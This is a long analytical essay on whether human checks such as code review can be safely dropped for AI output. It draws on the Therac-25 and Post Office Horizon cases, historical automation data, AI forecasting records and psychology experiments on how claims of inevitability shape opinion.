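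The final accident, at Yakima in Washington State, had a different cause, so correcting the Tyler error did not prevent it. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, and whenever it was zero, the machine skipped a check on the turntable's position. Leveson and Turner argue that fixing individual bugs does not make such a machine safe, because there may always be another. AECL's eventual changes included independent hardware that could shut off the beam.

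The interlocks belong to this history because they were a substitute for a human check. An operator can't see radiation or stop a beam that does its damage in less than a second. People who say that software can safely take over from a person often have a backstop like this in mind, and the Therac-25 shows how easily a later designer can decide that it is redundant. The missing interlocks weren't the only cause, since the machine also had obscure error messages and software that a single programmer had written with little documentation. But the error that killed a patient in Texas only blew a fuse in Chicago, because the machine there had interlocks.

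### Computer evidence and the Post Office

Until the end of the 1990s, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer record to prove that the computer had operated properly at the relevant time, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. Courts didn't require much proof. In 1993, for example, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working normally.

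The Law Commission, an official body that recommends changes to the law, proposed in 1997 to abolish the requirement. It argued that section 69 did nothing about the most common problem, people entering the wrong data. It also argued that complying was getting harder as computers became more complicated, and that someone who received a printout might have no way of knowing whether the computer had been working properly. The Commission was content to rely on an old common law rule that courts presume mechanical instruments were in order unless there is evidence that they weren't. Judges had applied this rule to devices such as speedometers and traffic lights. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

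The comparison was an analogy, and its weak point shows when we apply Bartha's test and ask what made the conclusion true in the source case. A court can reasonably presume that a speedometer works, because it does one simple thing, anyone can test it against another speedometer, and a broken one usually stays broken. A large computer system can produce thousands of correct results and then a wrong one, with no visible sign of the error. The Commission had quoted a legal scholar's view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or due to wrong data. The computer scientists Peter Ladkin, Bev Littlewood, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas rejected that view in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* (2020), pointing out that large programs contain many bugs, some of which appear only in rare circumstances.

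As the law changed, the Post Office was installing in its branches Horizon, an accounting system from a company that became part of Fujitsu. The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to cover any shortfall the system showed. Many said they had taken nothing and couldn't explain the missing money. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions. Seema Misra, who was pregnant, went to prison in 2010 after a jury found her guilty of stealing £74,000.

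In principle, a defendant could defeat the presumption, but the defendant had to produce evidence of a fault first. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults, and a subpostmaster who didn't know that a particular bug existed couldn't ask for the file on it.

Horizon's defenders could also correctly point out that it handled enormous numbers of transactions without trouble. But this is weak evidence about the accounts that ended up in court, because even a very reliable system can cause a large share of the few shortfalls that appear. In an invented example, 10,000 branches each produce an account every month, or 120,000 a year, and the software wrongly shows a shortfall in one of every 10,000. It is right 99.99% of the time and still creates 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest staff cause another 12, the software has caused half of the shortfalls that investigators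 see.

More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Bugs had created false shortfalls. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions, including Misra's, and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate or disclose problems with the system. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

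Section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters. Years after its repeal, Fujitsu employees were still signing witness statements with a standard paragraph, very close to the old legal wording, saying that the system had been operating properly. Courts that had accepted a store detective's word might well have accepted Fujitsu's. The old rule would at least have required the prosecution to prove that the system was working properly, and a defence lawyer could have asked the witness how they knew. A duty to disclose known faults would probably have helped more than either rule.

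In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, which was still the law in England and Wales 25 years after the repeal took effect.

### What the four disputes have in common

All four disputes involved a comparison with something that already worked, but the comparisons differed in how much evidence they provided about the machine's performance without a human check.

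| Check | Case for removing it | What remained to catch errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight engineer | Millions of flights by similar jets with two pilots | Two pilots who checked each other | Two-person crews became standard |
| Second pilot during the cruise | Simulator trials and planned technology | A sleeping colleague | EASA set the idea aside |
| Machinist's control of the cut | Air Force demand and the promise of central control | The machinist, who still stood by | Numerical control spread |
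| Hardware interlocks on the Therac-25 | The record of machines that still had interlocks | Software and confusing error messages | Six overdoses, then new hardware |
| Proof that a computer was working | The presumption about mechanical instruments | Defendants without access to fault records | Hundreds of wrongful convictions |

The case for removing the flight engineer was the only one based on a long record of similar machines operating without the check. The two disasters lasted as long as they did partly because the organisation investigating complaints believed its own machine couldn't be at fault. AECL told hospitals that an overdose was impossible, and the Post Office told subpostmasters that the shortfalls were real. Independent investigators examine airline accidents, which makes it easier to discover that removing a check was a mistake.

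These cases can't show how often removing a check ends badly. The Therac-25 and Horizon are famous because they were disasters. Even if four disputes had been chosen at random and two had ended in serious harm, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The cases also can't separate the effect of losing the check from other causes, since nobody ran Horizon prosecutions under both rules or built a Therac-25 with the old interlocks for comparison.

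A single case can still expose a mistake in reasoning, and the one the Therac-20 exposed is easy to repeat with AI. If a company finds few serious faults in a year's worth of AI-written code that people reviewed before release, that result depends on both the agent and the reviewers. To judge the agent alone, the company would need to count the faults in the agent's code before review.

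## Counts of past automation and the record of forecasts

Nobody seems to have counted how often people drop a human check, or how often doing so goes well. The nearest count comes from labour economics and covers whole jobs. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) traced the 271 occupations used in the 1950 US census to 2010. Census officials fold an occupation into a broader category when it gets too small, so he examined every case where they had renamed or merged one and considered why.

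Many occupations, such as boarding-house keeper, had disappeared because people no longer wanted the service. Telegraph operators lost their work when the telegraph became obsolete. Bessen doesn't count this as automation, since customers gave up telegrams rather than having a machine send them. He could attribute the disappearance of only one occupation, elevator operator, largely to automation. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* repeats a breakdown from the news site Quartz, which lists 32 occupations lost to falling demand, five to obsolescence and one to automation.

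That makes 38 losses out of 271 occupations, or 14%. Automation accounts for one of them, about 0.4% of the total. Assigning causes is partly a matter of judgement, but counting all five obsolete occupations as automated would raise that share only to about 2%. Elevator operator is the one occupation on the list lost to automation, so it is a poor example of how automation typically affects an occupation.

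### An occupation is not a check

Automation was extensive in those sixty years, but nearly all of it was partial. Cash machines took over much of the handling of cash, yet the number of bank tellers (counted as full-time jobs) grew by 2% a year after 2000, because branches had become cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. In the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour of weaving a yard of cloth, but the number of weavers rose because cheaper cloth sold so well. Bessen adds in a later column that demand eventually stopped keeping up with automation and weaving jobs fell, and that AI may not follow the pattern of earlier computers.

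An occupation consists of many tasks, and a human check is usually just one of them. Banks let cash machines handle a huge number of withdrawals with a card and a PIN, without a teller looking at the customer or counting the notes, yet the census still counted tellers. Programmers likewise stopped reading compiler output but remained programmers. The 0.4% therefore can't be the chance that a human check will disappear, which is probably much higher.

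Bessen's figure is relevant to a different claim, that automation normally leaves no people in the work. That outcome has been rare. If a machine takes over reading code, the reviewer will probably still have a job, which may include other checks.

His method is more useful here than his result. He started from a list of occupations that officials drew up in 1950, before anyone knew which would survive. By contrast, people who cite elevators and compilers as analogies chose those cases already knowing the outcomes.

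### How memory distorts the success rate

Forgotten failures can make dropping human checks look far more successful than it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies made 100 proposals to drop a human check, of which 40 succeeded and 60 failed. People remember half of the successes, because they use the machines every day, but only 5% of the failures, because a company that brought its inspectors back had little reason to tell anyone. That leaves 20 successes and 3 failures in memory, so dropping a check appears to work 87% of the time (20/23), when the true figure is 40%.

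Selective memory can also make dropping a check look riskier than it was. Safety engineers study accidents such as those with the Therac-25, but nobody writes a case study of a check that a factory dropped without incident. The table shows how each kind of selective memory distorts three different success rates.

| True success rate | Apparent rate if people remember 50% of successes and 5% of failures | Apparent rate if people remember 5% of successes and 50% of failures |
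|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 1% |
| 40% | 87% | 6% |
| 80% | 98% | 29% |

In the middle column, dropping a check seems to work more often than not even when it fails nine times out of ten. Collecting more stories wouldn't help, because they would come from the same skewed memory. The distortion is easy to correct if we know how much more memorable successes are than failures. In the first example they are ten times as memorable, so dividing the remembered odds of 20 to 3 by ten gives the true odds of 2 to 3. Nobody knows that ratio for real cases.

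### Technologies that people turned down

The history of technology has a similar gap. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argues that people remember the dangerous weapons that states built, forget those that were proposed but never built, and so underestimate how common restraint is. For example, governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas's list of delayed or abandoned technologies contains about 160 candidates, though Maas says many need much more investigation.

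The 160 cases don't show how often people hold back from a technology, because nobody knows how many technologies they could have held back from. It is also hard to say which cases belong on the list. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. That delayed the technology, but it was hardly a decision about risk. When a government cancels a weapon, historians may be unable to tell whether it feared the consequences, ran short of money or thought the weapon would never work. Maas warns against always assuming that the government doubted the weapon would work, since that would explain away every case of restraint.

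The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower definition. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, somebody resists a temptation when they could expect to gain a lot from a technology but hold back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated: geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

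Geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. But Rick Korzekwa, who drew the lessons together in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, thinks the biggest reason for doubt is that nobody knows who had a strong incentive to pursue these technologies. A covid vaccine that arrived a month or two earlier would have saved many lives but might not have earned its maker much more money. He can't say whether the incentive in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

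Most decisions to keep a human check don't fit the definition of a resisted temptation, so even a complete list of such temptations would leave them out. An airline that left one pilot awake during the cruise would save on wages, but it would lose an aircraft if the arrangement failed. When European regulators set that idea aside, they were protecting the airlines as well as passengers. A software company that keeps its reviewers is mostly protecting itself.

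Korzekwa's cases also show that caution can keep people from learning whether a technology is safe. Opponents of geoengineering experiments object that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but that is partly because opponents have stopped the experiments. A team that refuses to test an AI system without human review, even in a sandbox, will similarly have little evidence about whether the system is safe without it.

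These cases also count against the strongest claims of inevitability. Karpf quotes two such claims from 1998 in *The myth of technological inevitability*. Andy Grove of the chip maker Intel said, "Whatever can be done, will be done." Richard Seed, who wanted to clone human beings, said, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." Nobody is known to have cloned a person since. Somebody still might, but the trouble with a forecast that has no date is that it can never turn out wrong.

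The essay *Are technologies inevitable* takes a more moderate position. It concludes that people can probably do a lot to change when technologies arrive, in what order and in what form, but that the major ones tend to arrive eventually. If the end of human checks on AI follows the same pattern, it may be hard to prevent, but people would still greatly influence when each check is removed and what replaces it.

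### Ninety years to automate a telephone call

Automation can take many decades, as it did with telephone switching. Callers originally told an operator whom they wanted, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to make these connections in 1889. AT&T, which dominated the US telephone business, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. It replaced its last local operators, on an island off California, in 1978.

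In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) examined why AT&T took so long to replace telephone operators with machines. AT&T had money, capable managers and its own equipment factory, so the usual explanations for slow adoption don't apply. Part of the reason is that the machines it tried in the early 1900s neither saved much money nor improved the service. AT&T began recommending machines to its local companies in 1917, after they had matched operators on speed and errors and looked likely to save money in large cities.

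The operator also did more than connect calls. She helped people who didn't know how to reach someone, timed calls and wrote the tickets for billing. AT&T had to find another way to do each of these things, rewire its exchanges and teach the public to dial. Telephone numbers were also an obstacle, because callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, and a dial had only digits. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that people could dial the start of the exchange's name.

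The remaining delay was mostly about money. Among n subscribers there are n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so a village with 200 telephones has 19,900 and a city with 45,000 has just over a billion. Manual switching became much harder as a network grew, so a machine that paid for itself in a city could lose money in a village. Dial service covered 32% of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the last 40% took another 38 years. The Depression and the Second World War were too short to explain such a long delay.

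Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, found that the number of young women working as telephone operators fell quickly, by 50–80%, once a city switched to dial. Bessen lists telephone operators as an occupation that shrank rather than vanished, so a count of vanished occupations leaves out this change, even though callers lost the person who had handled almost every call.

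Code review, like the operator's job, serves more than one purpose. Besides catching faults, in many companies it is how juniors learn and how somebody takes responsibility for a release. A company that drops it will need other ways to do both. That could slow the change, though probably not by decades, since software needs no new wiring. Feigenbaum and Gross chose AT&T because its slowness was a puzzle, so it can't be treated as typical of automation. Farmers, by contrast, adopted hybrid seed corn quickly wherever it suited local conditions, because they could go on farming much as before.

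### Forecasts that missed in both directions

In 1940 a Congressional hearing on job losses raised the prospect that telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" within a few years. This did happen, but more than three decades later than forecast.

Forecasts about AI have often overestimated how much work machines could do. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but in 1985 they couldn't. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne, with a group of machine learning researchers, reviewed 70 occupations and judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 of them, including accountants and bank loan officers. Bessen pointed out three years later that none of the 37 had been fully automated. Three years is a short time, but their claim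 was about technology that already existed.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years. In 2025 American hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology, a record. That number shows that hospitals rejected his recommendation, but it doesn't measure how well AI reads scans. Hinton has since said that he meant only the reading of images and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even so, a hospital that had followed his advice would now be short of radiologists.

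AI has also reached milestones sooner than careful forecasters expected. In 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. One such surprise doesn't prove that he was badly calibrated, because events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve.

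The AI Futures Project offers a longer record. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has AI overtaking human researchers during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February 2026, compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that in the spring Daniel Kokotajlo moved one of his forecasts from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast was for AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed.

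Three months later these forecasts had changed a great deal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Others revised their views too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

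The 2027 date is still a forecast, and METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But the acceleration surprised even some of the most bullish forecasters, so Simon's failure is a poor reason to assume that today's forecasts are also too early. People remember Simon's prediction partly because it was so wrong, which makes it as selective an example as the elevator. The AI Futures Project builds a better record by writing down its predictions and grading them later.

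None of these forecasts is about human oversight. An AI that outperforms every human researcher might still be worth checking, especially if its mistakes could do more damage. The forecasts matter more for planning, because if the November revision is right, companies have less time than they thought to compare automated checks with human reviewers.

### Which past cases to count

Estimating a probability from history requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases from which to take the frequency. Bessen's occupations suggest that complete automation almost never happens, while a collection of remembered successes suggests that it nearly always works. Even people who class AI with earlier technologies reach different conclusions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* concludes that people can and should stay in control of AI, whereas Troughton-Smith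 compares AI to compilers and expects manual review to disappear.

The best reference class consists of proposals to drop a particular human check, recorded before anyone knew the result. A historian could build one by Bessen's method, listing every human check that a country's safety rules required in 1950 and finding out which survived, why the others were dropped and what replaced them. Failures would then be as easy to find as successes. The historian could also compare cases that had a precise specification and an independent backstop with cases that had neither. Even this list would consist mainly of checks on machines that don't pursue goals, so it would provide little evidence about errors that concentrate where nobody checks.

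For a company deciding whether to stop checking AI output, the most relevant cases are the few checks that it or others doing similar work have already dropped. Suppose a company has dropped ten such checks and none has led to serious trouble. If the ten cases are independent and much alike, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten clean results would happen about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). After fifty clean results, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 6%. Each time the company changes to a new model, it would also have to decide how many of the old results still count.

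## How claims of inevitability affect people and policy: experiments, surveys and hearings

A forecast that human oversight will disappear can help bring that about if people act on it. How often this happens depends partly on how people react to being told that an outcome is inevitable. Psychologists have studied this reaction for elections, tuition fees and traffic laws, but hardly at all for AI.

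### Warming to the likely winner

People may start to like an outcome once it looks likely, even if they didn't want it. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) tested this in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*. In the week before the US presidential election of November 2000, they gave 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall in Palo Alto and Stanford University one of five versions of a survey. Every version described experts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections to within 1%. The versions differed only in the experts' forecast, which ranged from an eight-point win for Al Gore to an eight-point win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them, from 1 to 9.

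Republicans rated Gore higher when he seemed likely to win, and they rated Bush, their own candidate, lower when he seemed likely to lose. Democrats also rated Gore lower when he seemed likely to lose. They tended to rate Bush higher when he seemed likely to win, but this effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The 88 people who supported neither party didn't react to the forecasts, perhaps because they cared less about the result.

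The forecasts had much less influence than party loyalty. The published test statistics show how much of the variation in people's ratings each factor explains, once the other factors are set aside. For a statistic F with degrees of freedom a and b, the share is F × a / (F × a + b). For the ratings of Bush, this gives:

- Forecast: (2.96 × 4) / (2.96 × 4 + 271) ≈ 4%
- Party: (97.18 × 2) / (97.18 × 2 + 271) ≈ 42%

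Hearing that Bush would probably win therefore made people a little happier about it, but it didn't come close to changing whom they wanted.

An election forecast also tells people how many others support a candidate, so some respondents may have been following the crowd. To rule this out, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. Some students read about a rise and others about a cut, and the change was either large or small. Students found a large change more desirable the more likely it seemed, even if it was a rise, but the probability made no difference when the change was small.

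Programmers who care about code review might react in the same way to hearing that it will probably disappear. They would start to notice how tedious it was and how much time they would save. The forecast could then become a recommendation without any new evidence about safety, such as how many faults unread code contains.

### Why certainty matters

Other experiments had found the opposite reaction, which psychologists call reactance. When people feel someone is taking away a freedom, they often value it more and resist. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suspected that which reaction people have depends on whether the restriction is certain.

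In one experiment, 76 students read that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who read that the change was certain liked it more, and students who read that it was only likely liked it less. Among frequent drivers, the two effects were about equal in size (standardised regression coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40). Students who seldom drove showed neither effect.

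People may also think a law is better simply because it faces no opposition. Laurin and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 258 Americans. Half read about a United States ban on using a phone while driving, and half read about the same ban in India. Both groups received the same hints about whether the ban was a good idea, but only the first group would have to obey it. Compared with people who read about India, those facing a certain ban at home said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them, while those who read that officials had even a small chance of rejecting the ban at home said it mattered more.

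This is hard to reconcile with the tuition experiment, in which students became more favorable to a fee rise that was only 80% likely. The difference may be that a fee rise costs money whereas a phone ban removes a freedom, but nobody seems to have tested this. The groups were also small, with about 25 students each in the speed limit experiment and about 32 people each in the phone experiment. Across all the students, the effects of the speed limit were borderline significant (p = 0.04 for the certain change and 0.06 for the likely one).

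If the 2012 result is right, telling programmers that human review will *probably* disappear could make those who already value it value it more. Calling the loss inevitable would calm only the people who believed it, and many won't, because experts still disagree publicly about where AI is going. Programmers who have always found code review a chore may not see losing it as a restriction at all, since they would gain free time.

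*Turning Restriction Into Change* describes an experiment that bears on the same distinction, comparing a voluntary environmental initiative with two mandatory versions, one absolute and one less so. People reported slightly more reactance to both mandatory versions than to the voluntary one, but neither difference was statistically significant. With about 110 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

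### After the change takes effect

Kristin Laurin later looked for the same tendency outside the laboratory. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), she compared people's attitudes in the days just before and just after a change took effect. Everybody already knew the change was coming, so any jump in attitudes would come from the change taking effect.

Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* describes surveys Laurin ran before and after two bans. In San Francisco, the 50 residents surveyed after a ban on plastic water bottles liked it more than the 29 others surveyed before it. In Ontario, she surveyed 127 smokers shortly before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and 121 shortly after it. All of them had already estimated how much of their smoking they did in those places. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize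 Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, the smokers surveyed after the ban gave lower estimates than they had at first, as if the ban had never affected them much. Those surveyed just before it didn't change their estimates.

The largest study followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Afterwards, nearly twice as many had become more positive about him as had become more negative. Even people who had wanted another candidate, or who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony, tended to become more positive. But more than a third of those whose views changed became more negative.

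Laurin couldn't randomly assign people to live under a ban, so something else that happened the same week could have affected their answers. The San Francisco study was tiny, and she preregistered only one of the three, publishing her analysis plan beforehand. But the results agree across three very different changes. The size of the shift probably depends on the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court established them in 1973, while a smaller shift followed its decision on same-sex marriage.

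These results suggest that people warm to a change more after living with it than after hearing that it is coming. If a company stopped reviewing code on a Monday, its programmers might feel better about the decision by Friday, long before anyone could find most serious faults. Their approval would therefore not be evidence that the code is safe.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 2002 or 2012 experiments. FORRT's replication database entry *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* lists a failed replication of a related 2005 study by Kay and other colleagues. Kakimoto and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments in Japan in 2026 and found the predicted effects in neither. The 2005 study was about how people judge victims when they feel their society is under threat, so the failure doesn't refute the work on likely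 outcomes. It is still a reason for caution, because both lines of research rest on the idea that people are motivated to defend the way things are.

### Beasts and viruses

An inevitability analogy presents an outcome as likely and encourages people to think of AI as something like a compiler or an elevator. The closest experiments on this effect are about metaphors.

In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. One version described crime as a beast preying on the city and another as a virus infecting it, but both gave the same statistics. Readers of the beast version were more likely to propose catching and jailing criminals, by nearly twenty percentage points in the first experiment, while readers of the virus version were more likely to propose social reform. Most people cited the statistics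 as a reason for their answer, and hardly anyone cited the metaphor. The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report, which suggests it worked by shaping how people read the facts that followed.

Gerard Steen and two colleagues challenged this finding in 2014. They ran four experiments that added a version without a metaphor, and in some of them they asked for people's opinions both before and after reading. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that American opinion about crime had shifted since their first experiments, so the old measures no longer worked well. With updated measures, they again found an effect of the metaphor.

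It seems that a metaphor can sometimes influence people's opinions, but that the effect is fragile. If this also holds for technology, calling an AI system "the new compiler" at the start of a discussion might lead people to see its mistakes as bugs that will soon disappear. But people who use this analogy state it openly as an argument, so listeners can object, as Reece did. Few readers of the Addison passage knew there was anything to object to in its crime metaphors.

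### Experiments about AI

No published experiment appears to have compared people who were told that AI or the end of human oversight is inevitable with people who weren't. Several experiments have tested other messages about AI, and they give an idea of how much a message can affect people.

The largest study, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Some respondents read a statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. In an optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity and new jobs. In a pessimistic version, the politician warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and in a balanced one, described the future as uncertain and mentioned both possibilities. All respondents then said whether they would sign an online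 petition and whether politicians should intervene.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

The balanced statement comes closest to testing the effect of inevitability, because it presents the future as open. People who read it were more likely to want politicians to act, which fits the idea that a sense of inevitability discourages action, but they were less willing to sign a petition themselves. The statement also mentioned job losses, so the experiment can't show whether the uncertainty or the job losses made people want intervention.

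The effects were also brief. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again a couple of months later, the groups no longer differed. The effect of a single statement may fade, but a programmer may hear the compiler analogy every week.

Managers have more direct influence over human checks than the general public. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three videos of about two minutes. The video presenting evidence that AI makes workers more productive had no significant effect on average, probably because most of the managers already believed it. Compared with a neutral video, the one presenting evidence that AI replaces workers reduced managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so about two-thirds of those who saw it scored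 below the neutral group's average. Managers who saw this video also planned to employ fewer people, so they weren't simply choosing workers over machines.

This result could matter for the elevator analogy, which is about workers who lost their jobs. Someone who tells it to reassure a manager may worry the manager instead. This is only a guess, because Merritt and colleagues didn't test historical stories.

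*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports that Americans who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to favour a complete halt to AI development and use. Even without that information, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a ban. These supporters evidently either don't see AI as unstoppable or support a ban they expect to fail.

### Senators, chief executives and manifestos

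Researchers have also studied how people in politics and business use claims of inevitability. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One of the three main themes Leach identified was that AI is inevitable. William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia said, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," and Senator Cory Booker used the same image.

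In March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. At the hearing that July, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush with hardly anyone there to enforce the law.

Leach argues that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to this conclusion, but the transcript can't establish that. He may have decided that a pause had no chance because of the companies' incentives or a lack of votes in the Senate. His complaint about missing law enforcers also sounds like a call for rules. Although he had dismissed a pause as unrealistic, in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies that develop advanced AI to get a licence from an independent oversight body.

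There are other reasons not to read too much into the hearings. Leach gives selected examples rather than counting how often each theme came up, and the themes reflect one reader's interpretation. The examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, even though Leach says Altman never explicitly called AI inevitable. Ten witnesses came from industry, out of a total the paper gives as 16 in one place and 21 in another. But the subcommittee also heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prominent AI researchers who had signed the letter calling for a pause, so the debate did not entirely exclude the other side.

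The heads of AI companies make similar claims in writing. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared essays that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published in the autumn of 2024. Barkett argues that both essays present highly capable AI as the next stage of human history, so that other futures seem outdated rather than wrong, and that both acknowledge risks within a hopeful story. Barkett takes this resemblance between rival companies as a sign that such claims come partly from the companies' position. But the comparison covers only two essays, so the resemblance could also be imitation or coincidence.

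People can use the claim that AI's path is inevitable to support opposite policies. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examined texts by a research institute that fears AI could wipe out humanity, the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI developed as fast as possible, and an institute concerned with present harms such as bias. They argue that all three describe AI's path as largely fixed, and so narrow the range of policies that people consider. The texts only partly support this argument, because the research institute calls for an "off switch", which would be pointless if nobody could stop AI, and the institute concerned with present harms explicitly says that people can refuse harmful systems.

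Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite an earlier study of policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and used this as a reason for the government to take the lead. Someone who believes powerful AI is coming whatever happens could equally conclude that human oversight is hopeless or that it is urgent.

Claims of inevitability can also end an awkward discussion. In 2004 Paul Leonardi and Michele Jackson studied how companies justified two large mergers, AOL with Time Warner (which separated in 2009) and US West with Qwest. They argued that the companies' leaders presented the mergers as an inevitable result of new technology, which left little room to question whether merging was a good idea.

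These studies all show that people use claims of inevitability, and sometimes for what purpose. They can't show whether the claims changed anyone's mind, because a text doesn't record what its readers thought. Barkett says this about the two essays. To find out whether a claim changed minds, a researcher would have to compare similar people or committees who did and didn't hear it.

### What the public thinks

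Americans have heard many claims that AI is inevitable, but most are still uneasy about its pace, which suggests that such claims don't reliably make people content. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. In an Economist/YouGov poll from the same year, 71% said AI was moving too fast.

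These polls don't rule out an effect from the claims. Without the claims, the figure might have been 80%, or the claims might have raised it by provoking resistance. People can also believe something is inevitable and dislike it, as most people do with ageing. Pollsters asked about the speed of AI, so the results don't show how many people think anyone could slow it down.

Laurin also concludes from her field studies that polls taken before a change overestimate how much opposition will remain afterwards. This applies best to a change with a definite starting date, such as a smoking ban. AI in general has no such date. People have used chatbots for years, and most have still not come to like the pace of AI. A company's decision to stop reviewing code does have a starting date, so Laurin's conclusion is more relevant to it.

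### From opinions to what people do

Opinions about AI are a poor guide to whether people act on them. In a survey by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% of the whole sample did, or roughly one in fifteen of those who had said they would. Part of the gap is because the link came only at the end of the survey, but even this small inconvenience apparently stopped most people.

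The managers who saw the video about job losses also reported only what they intended to do. Nobody checked a month later whether their teams used less AI, and the survey had no question about whether people would still examine the AI's output. Managers could add or drop checks whether they adopted more AI or less.

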